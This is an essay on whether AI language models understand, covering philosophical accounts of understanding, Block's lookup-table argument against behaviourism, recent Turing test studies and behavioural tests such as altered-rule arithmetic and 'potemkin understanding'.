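# Understanding in AI systems: behavioural and architectural criteria, and whether capability boundaries are sharp or gradual

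## The two questions and the terms they need

Whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems understand anything is an old philosophical question that has fairly recently become an engineering one too. Descartes thought that no machine could ever arrange words to answer sensibly whatever anyone said to it. Millière and Buckner (2026) open their survey, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, with his claim and note that large language models now appear to challenge it. A large language model is a program that has learned to continue text by training on an enormous amount of it; most people encounter one as a chatbot. These systems pass professional exams and can talk about almost anything, but they also fail in ways that make some researchers doubt whether they understand anything, however fluent their answers. Much of the disagreement arises because people apply different standards for what would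 show understanding and have different pictures of how a system gets from lacking an ability to having it.

A small case shows how this happens. Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, a model made by OpenAI, what an ABAB rhyming scheme is. It answered correctly: the first and third lines rhyme, and so do the second and fourth. They then gave it a four-line poem in which the third line lacked its last word. The first line ended in "out", so the gap needed something like "shout". GPT-4o supplied "soft". When they asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it answered no. (The other two lines end in "frost" and "lost", so perhaps the model was matching the wrong pair. That is only a guess.)

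This kind of slip was common across seven models tested on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but after a correct definition they still failed about 40% of the tasks that asked them to write or edit an example. All seven models are now more than a year old, so the rates describe those systems, not today's.

A teacher and a sceptical colleague could both accept the transcript of the ABAB exchange and still disagree about whether GPT-4o understood the rule. The teacher might give it partial credit because, like many students, it stated the rule and can tell a rhyme from a non-rhyme, but failed when it had to use the two together. The teacher judges by the answers and thinks of understanding as a matter of degree. The colleague might give no credit at all, because people who understand the rule don't make that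 combination of mistakes. In the colleague's view, the correct definition probably came from something other than a grasp of the rule, perhaps from the many definitions of ABAB in the text the model learned from. The colleague treats the answers only as evidence of what produced them, and thinks the model either grasped the rule or didn't.

So they disagree about what counts as showing understanding and about whether understanding can be partial. An answer to one question doesn't settle the other. Mancoridis and colleagues judge by answers alone, like the teacher, but their formal definition says a model has the right interpretation of a concept only if it judges every relevant piece of text correctly, which rules out partial understanding.

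*Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, gives a cleaner example of the dispute over what counts as understanding. One program predicts how far an object falls by looking up the time in a table of observations, and gets 83% of a test right. Another uses Newton's formula, d = ½gt², which ignores air resistance, and gets 76%. The review's Dr Benchmark credits the table with deeper understanding because it scores higher. Its Dr Decode credits the formula because it captures how distance depends on time, which the table holds at best implicitly. Both scientists have the same facts, but Dr Benchmark considers the score at least part of what understanding is, while Dr Decode considers it indirect evidence of understanding.

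### What epistemologists mean by understanding

In epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, a common starting point is that understanding something means seeing how it fits together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) contrasts this with knowing a fact. You can know that it is raining by opening your eyes, with very little idea of what rain is or why it falls, but you can't come to understand the US Civil War that way. Even understanding why the coffee spilled means connecting the spill with something else, such as a knee that jostled the table.

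Philosophers also distinguish understanding why something is so from understanding a whole subject, such as politics, one of Jonathan Kvanvig's examples. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* discusses the second kind as "objectual" understanding. Understanding why something is so can take more than knowing the reason. Someone who learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides knows why they rise and fall, but Duncan Pritchard points out that we would expect that person to keep asking questions until they saw how the moon's pull produces a tide.

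Kvanvig and Alison Hills emphasise different things in explaining what "seeing" or "grasping" adds. Kvanvig emphasises connections. On his account, a person who understands has combined pieces of information into a unified body and grasps the explanatory and conceptual links between them. Hills emphasises what the person can then do, and speaks of "cognitive control". I may accept on someone's word that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, but have only a vague sense of how those two claims are related. If I understood, I could work with the relationship and draw further conclusions from it.

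Stephen Grimm explains such abilities by the structure of the thing understood. A car engine, for example, has parts that depend on one another, and assenting to a list of the parts is not enough to understand it. A mechanic who understands engines can anticipate how changing one part will affect the others, and can make sense of an unfamiliar engine. In *True Enough*, Catherine Elgin describes understanding a topic as a kind of know-how, knowing which inferences to make or avoid and what to criticise. Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, argues that a model can aid understanding by departing from the truth, because too much information hides the pattern. By this argument, Dr Decode's formula may aid understanding even though it is marked down for leaving out the air.

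Not everyone thinks these abilities distinguish understanding from knowledge. Emily Sullivan replies that knowledge requires ability too. For example, I know that a traffic light is red only if I would have noticed had it been green. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argued against most epistemologists of the time that understanding is a kind of knowledge. But philosophers broadly agree that someone can recite a correct explanation by rote without understanding it. This is the most important point for machines trained on vast amounts of text.

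Philosophers also disagree about whether understanding depends on how it was acquired. Kvanvig imagines a reader whose history book is full of errors about the Comanche, and whose dyslexia happens to turn every error into a truth. He holds that the reader could still come to understand the subject. Pritchard and others find it implausible that anyone could understand the world through that sort of luck, and think the grasp must come from a reliable source or method. The dispute matters for language models because they learn a subject very differently from the way a student does.

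Most of these accounts fit a working definition of understanding as grasping how the parts of a subject relate to one another, well enough to explain, infer and handle new cases. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) starts from much the same idea and divides it into three tiers. By this definition, GPT-4o succeeded at explaining but failed on the new case. People disagree about whether understanding requires anything more. Most of this work in epistemology concerns understanding events, subjects and people. It has less to offer on what it takes to understand a concept or a language, which is often what people ask about a language model.

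The obvious candidate for "anything more" is consciousness. The feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether someone understands. Henk de Regt argued that people can have either one without the other, and Frank Keil found that people often believe they know how a helicopter gets its lift or how pedals drive a bicycle when they are badly wrong. It is less settled whether understanding needs some kind of conscious experience. Chen and colleagues report that earlier writers tended to dismiss the idea, while some recent ones think that consciously imagining things is essential. Anyone can repeat that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth. Seeing the two represented by a bowling ball and a peppercorn seems to add something, but it is an open question whether this deepens the same understanding or gives a different kind that a system without experience could never have. The working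 definition does not require consciousness, so anyone who wants to add that requirement has to argue for it.

### How a language model works

A language model is an artificial neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each input by the weight on its connection, adds up the products (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …), applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. During training, an algorithm sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them slightly to reduce a measure of error on millions or billions of examples.

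The basic task is next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). After "To be or not to", a well-trained network should put most of the probability on "be". To write, the network picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs again.

Most language models use a design called the transformer. Its distinctive component, attention, updates the network's encoding of each token with information from the other tokens, in proportion to their relevance. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention allows the encoding of "it" to include information from "class". Researchers use "scale" to mean the number of weights in a model, the amount of training data or the amount of computation used in training.

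Training on raw text produces what Millière and Buckner call a base model, which continues passages well but follows instructions unreliably. Developers then turn it into a chatbot through post-training, first on examples of prompts with good responses and then on human rankings of its answers, so that it tends to produce helpful, honest and harmless ones.

Many models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Since every token the model writes becomes part of its next input, the steps work like notes on scratch paper, and a long chain gives the model many passes through the network before it answers. It isn't clear how much this helps with failures of the ABAB sort. Mancoridis and colleagues had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, judge whether it was an example. On a scale where 0 means no self-contradiction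 and 1 means no better than guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64, and the three reasoning models o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini scored 0.03, 0.04 and 0.16. But DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, scored 0.13, so the chain of thought can't be the only reason for low scores. And although DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself much less than GPT-4o, it failed about as many of the tasks that asked for an example of a concept it had correctly defined (39%, against 38% for GPT-4o).

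### Three things called architecture

People often say that a system's "architecture" settles whether it can understand, and they can mean at least three different things by it.

Engineers usually use "architecture" to mean the design fixed before training: the components, their wiring and the operations they permit. Under a strictly architectural criterion, whether a system can understand depends on that design. Two networks with the same design can do entirely different things after training on different data.

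Those two networks differ in the organisation that training has produced in the values of their weights. Researchers search this organisation for circuits. A circuit is a part of a trained network that experiments have shown to carry out an identifiable computation and cause some behaviour. A mechanistic criterion makes understanding depend on the organisation acquired in training.

The physical substrate is the material that does the computing. The same weights can run on different chips and give practically the same answers. On a substrate criterion, whether a system can understand depends on what it is made of, or on causal powers that no program supplies. The objection "it's only silicon" concerns substrate and would not apply to a transformer built out of living neurons, although "it's only a transformer", which concerns architecture, still would.

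The word "system" causes similar confusion. Chen and colleagues point out that "Do LLMs understand language?" is about a whole class of designs, while "Does GPT-4 understand English?" is about one trained model. One can also ask about a trained model with outside help, such as internet access or a person who prompts it to reason in steps. GPT-4o's trouble with "soft" is evidence about GPT-4o, but rather weak evidence about transformers in general.

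Millière and Buckner divide the evidence into properties of untrained models (architecture, learning objective and training data) and properties of trained models (behaviour and internal processing). Evidence about untrained models can settle some questions outright. For example, proofs in complexity theory show that transformers under stated constraints cannot solve certain problems without a change to their architecture or to how they run. It is also reasonable to ask whether a network that learns only from text could represent the world the text describes. That question arises from the data and the objective rather than the architecture, so it would apply equally to a text predictor without attention.

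Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy", the inference that a model pretrained to predict tokens does nothing else and therefore cannot reason. The inference fails partly because post-training optimises the model for other things, and partly because the objective that shaped a system doesn't fully describe what the system does. For example, evolution shaped human brains through survival and reproduction, yet people can do algebra. Pointing out the fallacy doesn't establish that any model reasons, but it does mean that answering many questions requires examining the trained model.

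Cognitive science distinguishes competence, the underlying ability, from performance, which is how well someone does on a given test. A model can perform well without the competence if the test questions were in its training data, or if some superficial pattern happens to correlate with the right answers. It can also perform badly despite having the competence if the test makes some other demand that interferes. GPT-4o may have answered "soft" because it had no working grasp of the scheme. It may also have had one but been hindered by the format, since it had to fill a gap in the middle of a poem whose neighbouring lines ended in "frost" and "lost". We can't tell which from one answer. Millière and Buckner recommend testing models on new items under controlled conditions and studying the internal mechanisms that cause their answers. Anyone who blames the format should be able to get the right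 word by changing it.

With these terms in place, the two questions are separate.

One question is what would show that a system understands. Under the behavioural criterion, it is the system's actual and possible responses, however they come about. Other possible criteria are the system's design before training, the organisation that training has built inside it, and the material it is made of.

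The other question is whether systems gain an ability by crossing a categorical boundary or by moving along a gradient as some variable, such as scale or training time, changes. A categorical boundary is a division that has no intermediate cases or at which the mechanism changes. A gradient is a range that a system can cross in small steps, with every intermediate degree possible.

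## Behaviour as the criterion, and the machine that answers from a table

A defender of the behavioural criterion has to consider everything a system would say across all the exchanges it could have, because a single performance can be misleading. A monkey at a typewriter could, with fantastic luck, type sensible answers to an hour of questions, and a student who freezes in an exam may understand the subject well.

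The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) sets out a strong version of this view in order to attack it. On this version, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. By "intelligent" Block means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than other people. People who are paralysed, or who feign stupidity perfectly, still have the capacity even if they never use it. Block also lets the behaviourist assume a definition of "sensible" that doesn't mention intelligence, so that the result doesn't depend on how gullible a judge is. Replacing "is intelligent" with "understands" gives the behavioural criterion in its strongest form.

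Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, explains the appeal of the behavioural criterion with two comparisons. Some people think intelligence is like a bad cold, which has a hidden cause, so a boy can cough and stay in bed without being ill. Others think it is like being fluent in Italian. If Pietro has just chatted with you for an hour in perfect Italian, it would be silly to say that he is only faking fluency to get a scholarship.

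Alan Turing made the classic case for judging machines by their conversation in 1950. He thought "Can machines think?" was too vague to be worth discussing, so he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and has to say which is which. This setup keeps looks and voices from affecting the judgment, while the questions can cover almost anything people do. Turing also pointed out that we can't observe other people's thoughts and normally just assume that they think. It would be odd to hold a machine to a stricter standard if nobody could tell its conversation from a person's. He regarded passing as sufficient for thinking but not necessary, because a machine might think in a way quite unlike ours and fail the test for that reason.

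Daniel Dennett later defended a more general view. You can predict a chess computer's next move far more easily by assuming that it wants to win, knows the rules and will choose a good move than by tracing its circuits. Dennett called this method the intentional stance. On his view, a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as having them reliably predicts what it does and captures a pattern you would otherwise miss, and there is no further question of whether it *really* has them.

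Dennett's standard is demanding. Anyone who credited GPT-4o with understanding the ABAB rhyme scheme would have wrongly predicted "shout" instead of "soft". Under it, we should attribute understanding only as far as such predictions succeed, which leaves room for partial understanding.

### Turing tests in 2025 and 2026

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* quotes Turing's prediction that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

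Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran a controlled Turing test with 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each interrogator chatted on a split screen with a person and an AI system for up to five minutes, then judged which one was human. In some games the language model had little more than an instruction to pass as human and some background facts. In others it was also told to play a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, skips full stops and mostly answers in fewer than five words. The study included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot a weak opponent.

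The table gives the share of the 1,023 games in which interrogators picked the machine as the human. Guessing would give 50%.

| AI system | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
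| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, interrogators in both groups chose GPT-4.5 over the real human significantly more than half the time, and Llama did about as well as the people it competed with. Turing's 70% was a forecast, not a pass mark, but GPT-4.5 and Llama met it even without the persona, when interrogators correctly identified them only 64% and 62% of the time. ELIZA missed it by less than three percentage points among the Prolific participants, which suggests the figure isn't very demanding.

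This is good evidence that people can't reliably spot these models in a short chat, but much weaker evidence that the models understand anything. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They mentioned style most often when explaining their verdicts. Some judged ELIZA human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. One of the most accurate reasons for calling a witness human was that the witness didn't know something.

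Jones and Bergen call the test a measure of humanlikeness, but they argue that superficial tricks can't explain a pass, because the machine has to seem more human than an actual person. This argument isn't very convincing, because a machine can beat a person on style if interrogators judge by style. The persona roughly doubled GPT-4.5's success rate, from 36% to 73%, and instructions about slang and full stops are unlikely to have doubled what the model understood.

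Other studies have had mixed results. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) followed Turing's instructions more closely with an older model, GPT-4, and only one participant mistook it for the human. They consider claims of a pass premature, although either the different model or the different rules could explain the difference in results. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a pass in Finland, where the researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. Judges were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. With only 36 games, though, the judges may still be moderately better than chance.

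### The table machine

These tests sample a few minutes of behaviour, whereas Block grants the behaviourist a machine that would answer sensibly in *every* conversation of up to an hour.

Two people can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. An enormous team picks out the ones in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps by working out what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say, and the machine stores them. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its next sentence, B. The interrogator replies with C, and the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C. It carries on like this until the hour is up. Philosophers now usually call Block's machine Blockhead. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched a similar one in 1956.

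The argument goes like this:

1. If the behavioural criterion is right, anything that has the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says is intelligent.
2. The table machine has that capacity.
3. The table machine isn't intelligent at all.
4. So the behavioural criterion is wrong, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

The machine's one-hour limit doesn't set it apart from people, who can't keep a conversation going for 500 years either, and the team could always make a bigger table for a longer test. Asking about this morning's news wouldn't show that the machine lacks intelligence, because an intelligent castaway wouldn't know the news either.

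The argument depends mostly on the claim that the machine isn't intelligent. Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". To show that performance can mislead us about intelligence, he describes a man who looks like a genius when he plays two chess grandmasters at once, but is only copying each one's moves against the other.

The claim seems, if anything, easier to accept for understanding. We expect someone who understands a subject to handle new cases, but every case is already in this machine's table. It finds a match and types the next line, whether the conversation is about rhyme or the US Civil War. Chen and colleagues' program that looked up falling times had the same weakness, but you could expose it by asking about a time missing from its table, whereas this machine's table has no gaps.

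Block's argument rules out one way of producing behaviour, answering from a table, and doesn't require the human way. He imagines meeting Martians who trade with us, enjoy our films and write for our journals, and then discovering that their minds work very differently from ours. He says it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent. So his argument doesn't support the claim that a language model can't understand because it doesn't work like a brain. It is also narrower than John Searle's Chinese room argument, which is directed at every program.

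### How large the table would be

Suppose people use 10,000 different words and an exchange lasts 100 words. Each of the 100 places can hold any of the 10,000 words, so the number of possible strings is

10,000¹⁰⁰ = (10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰.

For an hour-long test, Block considers a figure of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. He suggests saving space by limiting the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English, but that still leaves about 10²⁹³ strings of 100 words.

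Most of these strings are gibberish, so perhaps the table could leave them out, although an interrogator could still type gibberish. *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) assumes 5 bits of information per word of English, a deliberately low figure. At that rate, 100 words carry 500 bits, which gives about 2⁵⁰⁰, or 3 × 10¹⁵⁰, likely exchanges. The table would be much smaller but still far too big to build.

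Now compare this with what a language model can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this by training models on random data. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so a model can only reproduce them by memorising them. As the researchers added data, the amount that each model stored rose and then levelled off, at about 3.6 bits for each parameter. (The parameters are mostly the weights.) Llama-3.1-405B has 405 billion of them, so at the same rate it could memorise

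405 × 10⁹ × 3.6 ≈ 1.5 × 10¹² bits,

or about 180 gigabytes. This is an extrapolation, as the largest model in the experiments had only 1.5 billion parameters. The rate also depends on how one measures it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts it between 2 and 4 bits, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 in an experiment with random labels. But even a factor of ten makes no difference when the table needs 10¹⁵⁰ entries.

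A table of 1.5 × 10¹² bits could cover every possible string of only three words, even with one bit for each exchange, which is far too little to hold a reply. If we count only likely exchanges, it could cover strings of about eight words, because log₂(1.5 × 10¹²) is roughly 40 and each word takes 5 bits. This same Llama model, with the persona, did about as well as real people in Jones and Bergen's games. Those games had a median length of eight messages over 4.2 minutes, so the model wasn't looking up whole conversations.

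Millière and Buckner also conclude that language models aren't literally Blockheads. They accept that models memorise some of their training text word for word, but note that models also produce text that doesn't appear in it.

### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

An obvious reply to the table argument is that the machine is physically impossible. Shieber works out just how impossible. At 200 words a minute, speech carries about 16.7 bits of information a second, so a store of N bits covers at most

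log₂ N ÷ 16.7 seconds

of conversation. He imagines a store as large as the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across. It would last 36.6 seconds. Making the universe ten times older, and so ten times wider, would add only 0.6 seconds, since the length of the conversation grows with the logarithm of the storage. The limit drops to about 27 seconds once he allows for the time that signals take to cross the store. With a more realistic terabit per cubic centimetre, a ball one mile in radius would manage 5.6 seconds.

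Turing may have had a similar answer in mind. According to *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, Jack Copeland reads Turing's remarks in a 1952 radio broadcast as suggesting a reply based on practical limits on storage.

Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. He takes the behavioural criterion to be a claim about what intelligence is, and a counterexample can refute a definition even if it is too big to build. This seems right. He also suggests that technical ingenuity might shrink the table enough for a reasonable test. Shieber's figures make that look hopeless for a pure table in our universe, but they don't rule out a hybrid Block mentions, which combines a smaller table with a set of conversational tricks.

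Another reply is that the interrogator *has* detected intelligence, that of the people who wrote the table. Block agrees, but objects that the behavioural criterion can't distinguish a machine's own intelligence from somebody else's. This objection might seem to count against every machine, because people build them all. Block answers that if the table machine makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of that very pun, whereas a machine with general ways of learning and solving problems would come up with its own. By this test, a language model that repeats a joke from its training text is like the table machine with respect to that joke, but one that works out a new joke isn't.

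*On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) proposes a ground rule that would rule out this reply: sentient beings may not create the table by acting out the responses. Block's argument can survive that restriction. He says a machine whose table arose by cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, because it would still only be matching strings. So the table's human authors help explain why the machine's behaviour fools us, but they aren't the reason it lacks intelligence.

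### What a pass can prove

Shieber concedes that the table machine is conceivable and therefore that passing a Turing test doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. He asks whether passing could still come very close to proving that the machine has a general capacity and isn't using a table.

Imagine a black dartboard with a red patch of unknown size. If you throw 100 darts at random and 75 land in the patch, it probably covers at least half the board. Shieber treats conversations in the same way. Suppose a machine responds sensibly in more than three quarters of *k* exchanges chosen at random. If it could actually handle less than half of all possible exchanges, the chance of doing that well would be below

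e^(−k/16).

That is about 1 in 500 for 100 exchanges, and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. A machine that can keep up a conversation for a few minutes also can't be relying on a table of every conversation, because the table wouldn't fit in the universe.

Block had considered a similar amendment, which defines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly *without* an exponential explosion of search. Dennett pressed it on him in 1978 and told him that he advocated it. Block objects that the amendment is ad hoc, and that anyone who accepts it has stopped being a behaviourist because it puts a condition on what happens inside the machine. Shieber denies that it is ad hoc, arguing that forbidding exponential storage is a precise way of forbidding the machine to memorise all the answers.

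Dennett's amendment does give up the pure behavioural criterion, but we can still check some conditions on a machine's insides from the outside. For example, we can know that Llama doesn't contain the table without examining its internals.

Taking the dartboard argument much further raises two problems. First, it needs darts thrown at random, and interrogators don't choose their questions at random. When most of them make small talk, a pass is mainly evidence about small talk. Second, doing without a giant table is very weak evidence of intelligence. The version of ELIZA that Block describes took 200 lines of code, and he considers it totally without intelligence. Shieber claims only to have answered the table argument, not to have shown that passing is sufficient for intelligence.

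It's less clear whether machines that are neither tables nor bags of tricks are intelligent. Block also imagined a computer that calculates the path of every particle in your body and so types whatever you would have typed. He thought it arguably wouldn't be intelligent either, but this intuition is much weaker than the one about the table, because the computer reproduces everything that goes on in your brain. Shieber reports that Block later said the claim went too far.

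So behaviour doesn't define understanding, unless you are willing to say that the table understands. It is still evidence, sometimes strong evidence, but Millière and Buckner call it defeasible, meaning that further information can overturn it. For example, finding out how the chess player chose his moves overturns the evidence from his games.

The strength of the evidence depends on which other explanations it rules out. Few sceptics think a language model is literally a giant table. Beckmann and Queloz describe (and reject) the sceptical view that models rely on counts of word sequences and a broad collection of shallow correlations. These shortcuts could take up little space and still work on many sentences the model has never seen, so neither the storage calculation nor a few minutes of friendly chat is much evidence against them. Ruling out such shortcuts requires questions that a shortcut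 and a real grasp of the subject would answer differently, or an examination of the model's internal workings.

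## Behavioural tests designed to expose success without understanding

Linguists test whether a language model has grasped grammar or is using a shortcut by giving it the words "The keys to the cabinet" and comparing the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is". A model that tracks the structure of the sentence will assign a higher probability to "are", while one that matches the verb to the nearest noun, the singular "cabinet", will assign a higher probability to "is". Millière and Buckner report that modern models do well across many tests of this kind. Even models trained only on text in which the verb is right next to its subject can get the agreement right when many words separate the two.

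Tests like this suggest a more refined behavioural criterion for understanding, one that gives much more weight to the pattern of successes and failures across related tasks than to the total score.

With people, a score is usually enough, and Mancoridis and colleagues explain why. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables (it should be 5, 7 and 5) will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will catch the mistake. In their notation, an interpretation *f* of a concept labels every relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0), and *f\** is the correct interpretation. A keystone is a minimal set of questions *S* such that, for any interpretation *f* that a person might have,

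if *f*(x) = *f\**(x) for every x in *S*, then *f* = *f\**.

Keystone questions rule out only the misinterpretations that people have. A model that misreads a concept in a way no person would can still answer every keystone question correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin's sham villages. An exam that measures students' understanding well can therefore be a poor measure of such a model's.

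Researchers test for success without understanding in three main ways. They change the rules of a familiar task to see whether the skill transfers, check whether a system that can explain a concept can also apply it, and change the information that should decide an answer to see whether the answer changes too.

### Familiar tasks with altered rules

Base 9 has no digit for nine, so you carry as soon as a column reaches nine. The sum 25 + 37 is 62 in base 10 and 63 in base 9. Someone who understands carrying, and hasn't just memorised sums, should be able to do both.

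Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested GPT-4 and three other models of the time on 11 tasks they built on this idea. They called the altered versions counterfactual. To check that a model had taken in the new rule, they also asked an easier question that depended on it, such as which number comes next in base 9. These are some of GPT-4's results when they told it to think step by step.

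| Task | Usual rules | Altered rules | Check on the new rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-digit addition, in base 10 or base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Working out what a program does, counting list items from 0 or from 1 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal, with knights and bishops in their usual places or swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET, with the usual rule or a changed one | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |

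GPT-4 could correctly say where the swapped chess pieces stood, but its accuracy in judging the openings was only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models relied partly on procedures tied to the usual conditions. GPT-4's results in the other number bases support this. It scored 60% in base 8 and 74% in base 16, which are common in computing, but 39% in base 9 and 57% in base 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10.

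But GPT-4 had some ability to add in base 9. When Wu and colleagues put 16 worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy rose from 39% to 88%. Reading examples doesn't change a model's weights, so GPT-4 must already have had most of what it needed. Wu and colleagues stress that a gap remained and that extra examples were helping less and less. Both points seem fair. Still, it seems too simple to read the paper's title as a strict choice between reasoning and reciting, since they say the two can coexist on a continuum.

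They didn't test people. They suppose that people can adapt to new rules but may need time to show it, and they concede that base-9 addition could be slightly harder in itself because the answers tend to have more digits. Most adults would probably make many mistakes in base 9 at first, then far fewer with a pencil and some practice.

At least some of these results no longer hold for newer models. In *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025), GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every number puzzle in an experiment that varied the base. The experiment was small and used different tasks, so it isn't a retest of the whole 2023 suite.

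### Unable, or just unreliable?

A low score can mean that a model can't do something, or that it can but usually slips. Suppose two models each get 8% of problems right on the first try. One always solves the same 8% and never solves the rest, so extra attempts don't help it. The other has an 8% chance on every problem. Its chance of solving a given problem at least once in 32 attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.08)³² ≈ 93%.

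Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, ran eight reasoning models 32 times on each arithmetic problem, in base 7 and base 10. The smallest model, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, got 8% of three-digit base-7 additions right on the first attempt but solved 98% of them within 32. That looks much more like the second model. Blind guessing can't explain the result, since it would hit the right sum within 32 tries about one time in ten at best.

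But the same model never correctly multiplied base-7 numbers of seven or more digits. A larger model, DeepSeek-R1-14B, got 14% of six-digit multiplications right on the first attempt and 84% within 32 attempts. If it had had a 14% chance on every problem, it would have solved about 99% of them within 32 attempts, so some problems must have been much harder for it than others. Liu and colleagues warn that 32 failures don't prove a permanent limit. A correct answer among 32 attempts is also not much use to anyone who can't tell which answer is right.

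Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-rithmetic* that every frontier model they tested became less accurate at adding whole numbers as the numbers grew longer. Misaligned digits and failures to carry accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The alignment errors were often related to how the models split numbers into tokens. The carrying errors looked largely like independent random failures, roughly like the mistakes of an inattentive person who knows how to carry.

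### Explaining a concept and applying it

In a study by Mancoridis and colleagues, GPT-4o could define the ABAB rhyme scheme but couldn't complete a poem in it. When models in the study had to classify examples of each concept, their failure rate was 0.55 on a scale where 1 means no better than guessing. For yes-or-no questions, that is equivalent to getting about 27% wrong.

Some of the other tasks required more than understanding the concept. One type of prompt required a literary device in a passage about friendship that used dialogue and contained the word "gravity". Another required a three-by-three payoff table with no repeated numbers and a set number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (ones where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse). A student could understand Pareto optimality and still get that table wrong.

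Mancoridis and colleagues reply that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make these mistakes. They support this with examples of the models' failures but give no results from people who did the same tasks. Some of the examples, including the ABAB poem, are convincing, but we can't infer from them how often a competent person would fail the harder items.

Using a definition as the keystone is also a problem, because people can recite one by rote. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipate this objection with a further analysis, in which they gave a model credit only if it had also classified several examples correctly, then tested whether it could answer ten more questions. The stricter requirement helped only modestly. But ten more correct answers is a demanding standard, because even a model that gets each question right 90% of the time will get all ten right only about 35% of the time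 (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

They also devised a test that needs no human graders. When a model answers an exam question correctly, the test has it write related questions, answer them and grade its own answers. In one case, Claude asked how two people are related if one's father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, then marked the answer wrong.

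Averaged over nine models, the failure rate on this test was 0.62, again on a scale where 1 means guessing, so a model's grade was wrong about 31% of the time. The researchers call this a lower bound on potemkin understanding, because a model may also fail to detect its own mistakes. That holds only if every disagreement reveals a misunderstanding, and some may be slips like the carrying errors. Still, the reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.66 here, although it hardly ever contradicted itself about examples of the 32 concepts, so consistency on one set of tasks doesn't guarantee consistency on another.

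### Information that ought to change the answer

If a system understands a question, its answer should depend only on the relevant information. Logic problems make this easy to test, because whether a conclusion follows from its premises doesn't depend on whether they are true. When Wu and colleagues rewrote the premises of 81 logic problems to violate common sense, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 82.7%. In a separate analysis of the original kind of problem, the models did better when more of the premises were true, and when the correct verdict matched the truth value the model assigned to the conclusion.

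It is hard to count this heavily against them, because people also judge an argument more favourably when they believe its conclusion, as psychologists have long known.

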